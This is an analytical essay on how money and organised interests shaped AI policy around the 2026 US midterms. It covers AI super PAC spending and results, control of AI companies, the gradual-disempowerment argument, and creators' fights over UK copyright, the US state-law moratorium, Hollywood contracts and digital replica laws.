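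The economist Steven Levitt partly avoided this problem in 1994 by studying House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. Comparing these races removes the effect of lasting differences between the candidates, such as charm or name recognition. He found that an extra $100,000 in campaign spending raised a candidate's vote share by less than a third of a percentage point.

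### Who paid, and for what

Until recently, companies that mainly develop AI spent little on lobbying. According to *MIT Technology Review* (January 2025), OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic spent $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, though much of that concerned social media and other business. These federal totals leave out lobbying of state governments, which have passed many of America's AI laws.

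Much larger sums have gone to super PACs, American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited money as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The biggest industry-backed network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state AI laws. Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Each has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

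The table shows spending for and against candidates in 2025 and 2026.

| Groups | Main backers | Position | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future network | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Lighter regulation | about $38.5 million |
| Public First network | Anthropic's executives and staff, among others | Stronger regulation | $26.8 million |
| Other groups critical of the industry | Tech workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors, the crypto executive Chris Larsen | Stronger regulation | about $18 million |

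The first two rows rely on PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, which uses reports to the Federal Election Commission up to 11 November. The first row also includes $2.5 million from a newer group in the network, Building the Future, listed in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). The third row is the rest of the $44.4 million that Gage reports for all groups that favour stronger rules. Gage gives only $27.9 million for the industry side, but that figure seems to leave out money spent against candidates.

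On these figures, groups that wanted stronger regulation spent slightly more than those that wanted less. Olson's argument would not predict this if AI companies all wanted the same rules. But the groups that wanted less regulation were funded by Andreessen and Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm that invests in AI, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, while Anthropic and its staff have funded the other side.

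Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit linked to the Public First super PACs, according to Gage. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the gift on elections. The restriction has limited effect if the gift pays for other work and frees other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million to the super PAC network.

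The sums that groups announce can differ from those in official filings. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, but its official filing shows that its main super PAC had received $50.3 million by then (Leading the Future, 2026). Its next filing adds $25.2 million for the first quarter of 2026 (Leading the Future, 2026). The $125 million may include pledges or money that went to affiliated organisations. One of these, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors, according to Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks the technology industry's political spending.

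Four people gave almost all of the $75.5 million in the two filings. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, and the Brockmans gave $12.5 million each, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

Even so, the AI industry could afford to spend much more. AI super PACs on all sides spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI, with revenue of about $50 billion a year, takes in that much in roughly 14 hours. Lack of money is therefore unlikely to explain the industry's poor results.

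### What the campaign money achieved

The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, although Public First had outspent Leading the Future. The industry network kept one critic out of Congress but did not elect someone who wanted weaker rules, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan.

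Industry groups then became more cautious. Sledge found that, in the days before the general election, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a close race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Annie Andrews, who called Graham "Data Center Darline", defeated her.

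By Gage's count, the network entered three competitive general-election races and lost all of them. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) counts only South Carolina as competitive. Under either count, the network won mainly where its candidates were likely to win anyway.

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how this strategy can make a group look stronger than it is. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future modelled itself on, reported winning about 92% of its races. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

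The groups that wanted stronger AI rules did better, but the results do not show that their money decided many races. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Among the Public First candidates whom Gage names, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. If support for AI safety had decided these contests, the Republicans should have done well too. Two other groups critical of the industry, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, opposed ten general-election candidates between them, including Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, whom both opposed. All ten lost, but nine of them were Republicans.

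Hashim also thinks that AI did not decide most people's votes, except in some local races and the ballot measures on data centres. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Both can be true, since someone can care a lot about AI and still vote for the party they would have chosen anyway.

A campaign group can lose races and still influence lawmakers who fear becoming its next target. The cryptocurrency industry spent heavily in 2024, and Congress then passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, a type of digital currency. This suggests that the spending influenced Congress but does not prove it, because President Trump also supported the industry. Two years later, crypto groups spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate, and he won. White argues that these groups have now damaged the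 reputation for dominance that gave them much of their power in Congress.

Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million left, so it can still threaten lawmakers, and it says it is planning for 2028. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The industry seems to have had more success with the Trump administration. The Brennan Center (2025), a legal research and advocacy organisation, wrote that much of a federal AI plan repeated lobbyists' talking points. *As the US Midterms Approach* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) says that a December 2025 executive order against state AI laws served industry lobbyists. The Campaign Legal Center links such decisions to AI companies' donations to Trump's inauguration. Yet an administration that already disliked regulation might have made the same choices without the money.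 Researchers would need cases where officials changed their position after a donation, or where companies that gave nothing did worse, to separate the two explanations.

Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a strong AI law, possibly with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expects hearings and subpoenas. A new law would still need Trump's signature. A company that failed to elect its preferred candidates could also still influence the law's details. Lawmakers would have to decide which models count as powerful and which tests their developers must run, and they are likely to need the companies' advice on such technical questions.

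### Who controls an AI company

Within the limits of the law, AI companies choose which requests their models refuse, when to release them and who may use them. One such decision can affect hundreds of millions of people without any public vote, so the people who control a company have a direct form of power over AI even if they don't influence any law.

Wealth does not always bring this control. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and Fortune described the terms in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. On almost everything else, the seven founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their company. If all other shares split the remaining votes equally, an investor who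 bought a tenth of them would have about 5% of the vote and could not outvote the founders.

The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. They can do so without losing their majority, so they would have much less wealth but the same control. That control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can change if the company amends its rules.

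Whether this structure protects the public depends on what the founders and trustees want, and on whether the trustees would overrule the founders. OpenAI's experience suggests that legal control may not be enough. In November 2023 the board of its nonprofit parent dismissed Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire them. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but he returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

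### If governments need fewer workers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence even if nobody sets out to take it from them. Governments need citizens to work, pay taxes, serve as soldiers and staff public offices, which gives rulers a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. Workers can also strike, and soldiers can refuse orders.

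If AI did most knowledge and creative work, governments would have less reason to listen to the people who do it now. Companies and states that relied on AI would outcompete those that kept people in charge, so each would have a reason to keep relying on it. Whoever owned the AI could use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion in ways that made this reliance harder to reverse.

In the 2024 fiscal year, the US federal government got about 84% of its revenue from individual income and payroll taxes, and only about 11% from corporate income tax. If AI replaced a large share of wages, the government would have to collect more from companies or the people who own them. A few AI companies might then fund much of its budget, and the government would find it hard to ignore a threat by one of them to move abroad.

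States that live on oil revenue are the closest existing example of governments that do not depend on taxing their citizens' work. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) found that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. One explanation is that rulers who do not need to tax their citizens can more easily ignore them. But *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over long periods and found that they did not generally become less democratic as their resource income grew. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive even if a government stops depending on those taxes.

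Pensioners are another reason to doubt the disempowerment argument. Most do no paid work, yet they have a lot of influence in rich democracies because they vote in large numbers. Defenders of the argument can answer that pensioners live in countries that still need workers, and that most workers expect to grow old. Neither side can point to a direct test, because there has not yet been a country where almost everyone's labour is unnecessary.

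The United States is far from that situation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that total employment still grew in the occupations most exposed to AI. In 2026 voters also used ballots rather than strikes to restrict data centres, which AI companies need to grow. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data-centre capacity. Such votes have force only as long as officials carry them out. Today a government that ignored an election would need the cooperation of many police officers, soldiers and civil servants, and some would refuse. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a government with automated security forces would no longer face that obstacle.

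## How creators and rights holders have shaped AI rules

Creators and rights holders have much less money than AI companies, but they can pressure governments and employers in other ways. Famous musicians can turn a clause in a data bill into national news. Writers and actors can stop film production by going on strike, and labels and publishers own catalogues that AI companies want. Many voters also sympathise with artists whose voice or work a company has copied without asking.

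These advantages helped creators stall a change to British copyright law, defeat a ban on state AI laws in the US Senate and win limits on AI in Hollywood contracts. They have had little direct effect on rules about the safety of AI models.

### How concentration changes their influence

Each kind of pressure affects different people and companies. A strike can make a studio limit its own use of AI, but it cannot stop OpenAI from training a model, because OpenAI does not employ screenwriters. A rights holder can withhold a catalogue only if AI companies need permission to use it, which depends on the courts. Famous creators mainly influence politicians and the press.

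If income concentrates, the remaining stars and large owners can still organise easily, for the reasons Olson gave, but unions have a harder time. Suppose a union has 10,000 members who each earn $60,000 and pay 1.5% in dues, which brings in $9 million a year. Then half of them leave the profession, and ten of those who remain become stars and take over all the income of those who left. Total earnings are still $600 million, so the union still collects $9 million, but it has half as many people to join a picket line or write to their representatives. If it charges dues only on the first $1 million of each member's earnings, its income also falls, to about $4.6 million.

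Stars can partly make up for the lost numbers if they support ordinary members. A studio can replace an extra, but it can't easily finish a film after the lead actor walks out. Ordinary members then depend on the stars wanting the same rules.

### The British copyright dispute

In December 2024 the British government proposed letting AI companies train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Existing law allows such copying without a licence only in limited cases, such as non-commercial research. Creators objected that they would have to police the use of their work. A photographer whose pictures appear on hundreds of other people's websites, for example, cannot easily mark every copy as opted out.

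More than 1,000 musicians released a silent album in protest in February 2025. That May, over 400 creators and executives, including Paul McCartney, Elton John and Dua Lipa, urged the UK prime minister to make AI companies disclose which works they used. The film director Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, had proposed this as an amendment to a data bill. The Lords repeatedly voted for versions of it, but the government used its majority in the Commons to remove them.

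The bill became law in June 2025 without the disclosure duty. In return, the government promised to publish an economic assessment and a report on AI and copyright by 18 March 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* (2026).

The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts 11,520 responses to its consultation. *Dream machine* reports that, of the roughly 10,100 submitted through the online form, 88% wanted AI companies to need a licence in every case and 3% supported the opt-out plan. Most responses came from the creative side, and many followed templates that campaigners had distributed, so these percentages are better evidence of how well creative organisations could mobilise people than of public opinion.

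In March 2026 the government dropped its preference for the opt-out plan. The table shows how far creators' main demands had got by autumn.

| Demand | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| No training exception with an opt-out | No longer the government's preference, but not ruled out |
| A licence in every case | Not adopted |
| A legal duty to disclose training data | Under consideration |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Government promised a taskforce and an interim report |
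| New rights over voice and likeness | Consultation due in summer, not launched by mid-October |
| No copyright for works made wholly by AI | Government proposes to remove this protection, which dates from 1988 |

The change had other causes besides the campaign. Some AI companies and researchers also disliked the opt-out plan because they thought it was stricter than the rules in other countries. The government had little evidence that a looser law would attract investment, and large AI companies said they trained their main models outside Britain, usually in the United States. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the government also wanted to see how the law developed elsewhere.

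Creators' opposition probably explains why the government dropped a plan it had publicly favoured. Weak evidence and uncertainty abroad better explain why it did not replace that plan. Creators kept the existing law but did not get the disclosure duty that would help them enforce it.

Progress then slowed. Phelan petitioned Parliament for a disclosure duty in *Protect creators' rights*, which collected 10,463 signatures, enough for a written reply but far short of the 100,000 needed for Parliament to consider a debate. The government replied in August that it was still studying the idea. In October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee on culture and media, asked in a letter which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright, and what had happened to the promised work on labels and replicas (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

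Creators may have to fight the same proposal more than once. Australia ruled out a copyright exception for AI training in October 2025. A year later, a leaked plan showed that the government was considering an opt-out scheme like the one Britain had dropped, according to IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026). A union or trade association with permanent staff can keep following such proposals after celebrity campaigners have turned to other issues.

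### The 99–1 vote on state AI laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that companies could not cope with 50 different sets of rules. The Senate version instead made some federal money conditional on states pausing enforcement.

One law at risk was Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects people's voices, including against AI imitations. The state legislature had passed it unanimously in 2024 with the support of Nashville's music industry, so Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had a reason to oppose her party's leaders.

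Blackburn first agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate. The deal would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses, as long as those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics warned that companies could use this condition to challenge those laws. Blackburn withdrew a day later, saying that the ban could let technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban.

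The margin overstates the strength of the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal after the deal collapsed. The ban also had many opponents outside the creative industries. Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and child-safety groups had written against it.

Blackburn's vote may still have mattered. If all 47 Democrats and independents opposed the ban, they needed four Republicans to remove it, and only a few had openly objected. Blackburn was one of them, and the ELVIS Act gave her a local industry to defend. But she named children first among her concerns, and nobody can tell whether she would have accepted the compromise if musicians had been her only concern.

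Supporters of a national override tried again in late 2025 to pass it through a defence bill, but failed. President Trump then signed the December executive order against state AI laws. The order could not repeal those laws, but it directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court. It also called for a proposal for a national law that would leave some state rules alone, including those on child safety, but it did not list laws on voice and likeness among the exceptions.

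Later proposals offered creators more. Blackburn announced a plan for a national AI law that would override some state rules and include federal protection against replicas. In March 2026 the White House also suggested that Congress consider such protection, while leaving disputes over training to the courts. Such a deal could satisfy many performers and still block state laws on AI safety. Creators helped protect those laws in 2025 but might not do so again if Congress gives them what they want separately.

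### Hollywood's strikes and contracts

Film and television writers struck for almost five months in 2023, and actors for almost four. Streaming pay was a central issue in both strikes, but AI became one of the best-known issues. Writers feared that studios would generate first drafts with AI and hire people only to revise them, which pays much less, according to *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023).

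The studios first wanted to leave AI until the next negotiations, in 2026 (Fortune (2023)). The writers' contract instead established that AI is not a writer and that its output is not "literary material". Studios cannot make writers use AI software, and they must disclose any AI-generated material they give writers. ArcaMax reports that studios cannot give a writer an AI script and pay only the rewrite fee. But the contract did not stop studios from training AI on scripts they owned.

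In 2026 the writers reached a deal within weeks and without a strike, according to Fortune (2026). The actors then reached a deal too. The contracts kept the main protections from 2023 and added others.

| Issue | Writers, 2026 | Actors, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing people | 2023 rules stay | A fully AI-generated performer in a human role must bring "significant additional value" |
| Dubbing with a replica | Does not apply | Requires consent for films and shows that start shooting from July 2027 |
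| Replicas during a strike | Does not apply | Banned where consent is required and the performer could refuse to work |
| Licensing work to train AI | Union gets notice and can ask to discuss payment | Union gets notice and can ask to discuss payment |

The ban on replicas during strikes protects the actors' bargaining power. A strike costs a studio money because filming stops. If replicas could finish half the scenes, the studio could hold out longer.

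The rule on AI-generated performers followed a row over Tilly Norwood, a synthetic actress that an AI company presented at a Zurich festival in September 2025. The American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, responded that she was "not an actor". Under the new contract, a producer must compare what an AI performer would add with what a human, or that human's digital replica, could do. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) notes that the union can seek damages above what a human would have earned. Without that provision, a studio that broke the rule might have had to pay no more than it saved. The contract's phrase "significant additional value" is vague, so the rule's effect will depend largely on how arbitrators apply it.

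The Writers Guild of America (WGA) had planned to demand payment when studios' scripts were used to train AI, as ShofHub's *Writers Guild of America Demands Compensation for Use of Their Texts* (2026) reported in March. The union won only notice and the right to request a discussion, and the studio can refuse to pay.

The need to rescue the union's health fund may explain part of this. Studios were making fewer films and shows, and more production was moving overseas. With fewer jobs, more writers relied on coverage they had earned in better years, while medical costs rose quickly. The WGA expects the new contract to bring the fund at least $321 million extra. To get these contributions, the union agreed to a four-year contract instead of the usual three, according to its *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*. It has not confirmed that it also gave up payment for training, but pressing for one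 demand in negotiations usually leaves a union less room to insist on another.

Some lower-paid writers will still lose out. The minimum earnings to qualify for health coverage will rise from $46,759 to $53,773 in July 2027, partly because of scheduled pay rises. The fund will also depend more on well-paid writers. Studios used to pay 13% on only the first $250,000, so a $400,000 screenplay brought the fund $32,500. From May 2028 it will bring in $67,000. These changes show how a shortage of work, whatever its cause, can take up a union's bargaining power, but they don't prove that AI has shrunk the profession.

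Members approved both contracts easily. The writers voted 4,282 to 456 in favour (WGA (2026)). Among the actors, 91.4% of voters said yes, but turnout was 19.3%, so fewer than one in five eligible members voted for the deal, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*. Those who didn't vote may have been content with the deal, or may have worked too rarely to care.

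Studios also had their own reasons to accept limits on AI. American law does not give copyright to works without a human author, so a studio that filmed a purely AI-written script might be unable to stop others from copying it. Both sides wanted to avoid another long strike. These reasons help explain why studios agreed to keep human writers, but not why they agreed to pay actors at least a day's minimum wage for using replicas the actors had made themselves. That payment rule looks more like a result of bargaining.

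### Laws on digital replicas

A digital replica is a realistic computer-made copy of a person's voice or appearance. Copyright offers limited protection against digital replicas because it covers a particular recording, not the sound of the singer's voice. In *Beyond Copyright*, an article for Britain's Musicians' Union, Bosher examines whether musicians need separate "personality rights" to fill the gap.

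American states have moved fastest. Tennessee's law lets people sue over unauthorised imitations of their voice and, in some cases, sue the makers of tools designed mainly to produce such imitations. California passed two laws in 2024 with SAG-AFTRA's support. One cancels contract terms that let a company replace a performer's work with a replica, if the contract does not describe the uses clearly and the performer had no lawyer or union. The other requires permission from the estates of dead performers to use replicas of them.

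A proposed federal law, the NO FAKES Act, would give everyone in the country a right over replicas of their voice and likeness. Record labels, SAG-AFTRA, YouTube and OpenAI all back it. The technology companies' support suggests that laws like this pass partly because they place little burden on AI companies. A company can block requests for a famous singer's voice and still train on the singer's recordings.

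Victims of sexual deepfakes have also driven legislation. In 2025, Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated images. Teenage victims and their families played a large part in the campaign for the law. Performers also benefit from public anger about this abuse, so it is hard to say how much performers would have achieved alone.

Britain's performers' union, Equity, has adopted this broader case. On 30 November 2026 it published a letter asking the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, for personality rights. More than 6,000 people signed it, including Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet, according to Bryant's *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government* (2026). The rights would cover appearance, voice, mannerisms and movement, and would protect politicians and the public as well as performers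 (Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026)). The government had agreed in March to consider such a right, but found no agreement on its form or whom it should cover.

### Where stars, owners and ordinary creators disagree

Large rights holders often want AI companies to pay for licences, but many ordinary creators would gain more from limits on what AI can do. Suppose an AI company pays a label $50 million to train on a million tracks, and the label passes half to artists, or $25 a track. The label keeps $25 million and may lose very little. A musician with 40 tracks receives $1,000, but would be worse off than without the deal if songs made with the AI reduced their income from other work by $2,000 a year.

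The British government heard similar concerns about whether individuals and small companies would get a fair share of licence income. It decided not to intervene in the licensing market for now, but promised a working group for smaller creative organisations.

In Hollywood, the studios own most scripts, so they decide whether to sue AI companies or license the scripts to them. In an open letter described by IBC, the Writers Guild of America accused the studios of doing "nothing to stop this theft" and urged them to act. Several studios have since sued, but the writers' contract gives writers no automatic share of the money from a win or settlement.

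Rights over voice and likeness can also benefit some people more than others. Tennessee's law lets a record label sue on behalf of an artist it has under exclusive contract. This helps a singer who can't afford a lawyer, but it also strengthens the label's position in deals over AI voices. Stars can refuse a bad contract or charge a high price for their consent, while an unknown actor may agree to a replica to keep the job. Minimum pay therefore matters more to ordinary performers than the right to refuse.

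Creators also disagree about whether they want less AI. *Dream machine* reports that 86% of creators in a survey by Adobe, which sells AI tools, used generative AI. Someone who uses these tools can still want payment when their work is used for training, but probably would not support a broad ban. For *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 designers, writers and programmers about consent, credit and payment, and found that these demands are less straightforward than campaigns suggest. In earlier research they cite, some creators were willing to give up money in return for credit, which a licence between two companies might not provide.

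Creators and rights holders have worked together best when opposing a proposal. Stars, labels and illustrators could all reject the British opt-out plan without agreeing on how to divide licence fees, but a law that set those fees would force them to decide how the money should be split.

### Little direct effect on safety rules

In California, creators had less success influencing AI safety rules than replica rules. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the two replica laws that SAG-AFTRA supported. Less than two weeks later he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down. SAG-AFTRA had supported that bill too, and more than 120 people from film and television, including J. J. Abrams and Mark Ruffalo, had urged Newsom to sign it.

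SB 1047 is also one of the few cases in which creators campaigned over computing power, since the bill applied to models trained with more than a certain amount of it. Creators had the same fame and the same union as in their campaign for the replica laws, but they faced much stronger opposition. Much of the technology industry and some prominent Democrats opposed SB 1047, while the replica laws threatened few companies.

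Performers have joined other safety campaigns as individuals. The actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost all mental tasks. Many AI researchers also signed. No government has adopted the ban.

Creators may have had their largest effect on AI safety indirectly, when Tennessee's musicians, who were defending their voices, helped defeat the ban on state AI laws in the Senate in July 2025. If the ban had stayed, states might have had to give up federal money to enforce their own safety laws. California and New York both passed such laws later that year.

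Of creators' demands, disclosure of training data comes closest to the concerns of safety researchers. European law requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, which rights holders wanted so they could enforce copyright. The summary can also help outside researchers understand where a model's abilities or biases come from. But the disclosure rule does not require developers to test their models for dangerous behaviour, and European rules on such testing arose separately from concerns about safety.

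In a short letter to a parliamentary committee, Britain's minister for AI, Narayan (2026), wrote that safety and security were the government's "overriding priority" in regulating AI. The letter did not mention creators or copyright. That omission alone proves little, but officials have less reason to consult creators on safety and security, because creators lack the technical expertise that AI companies can offer.
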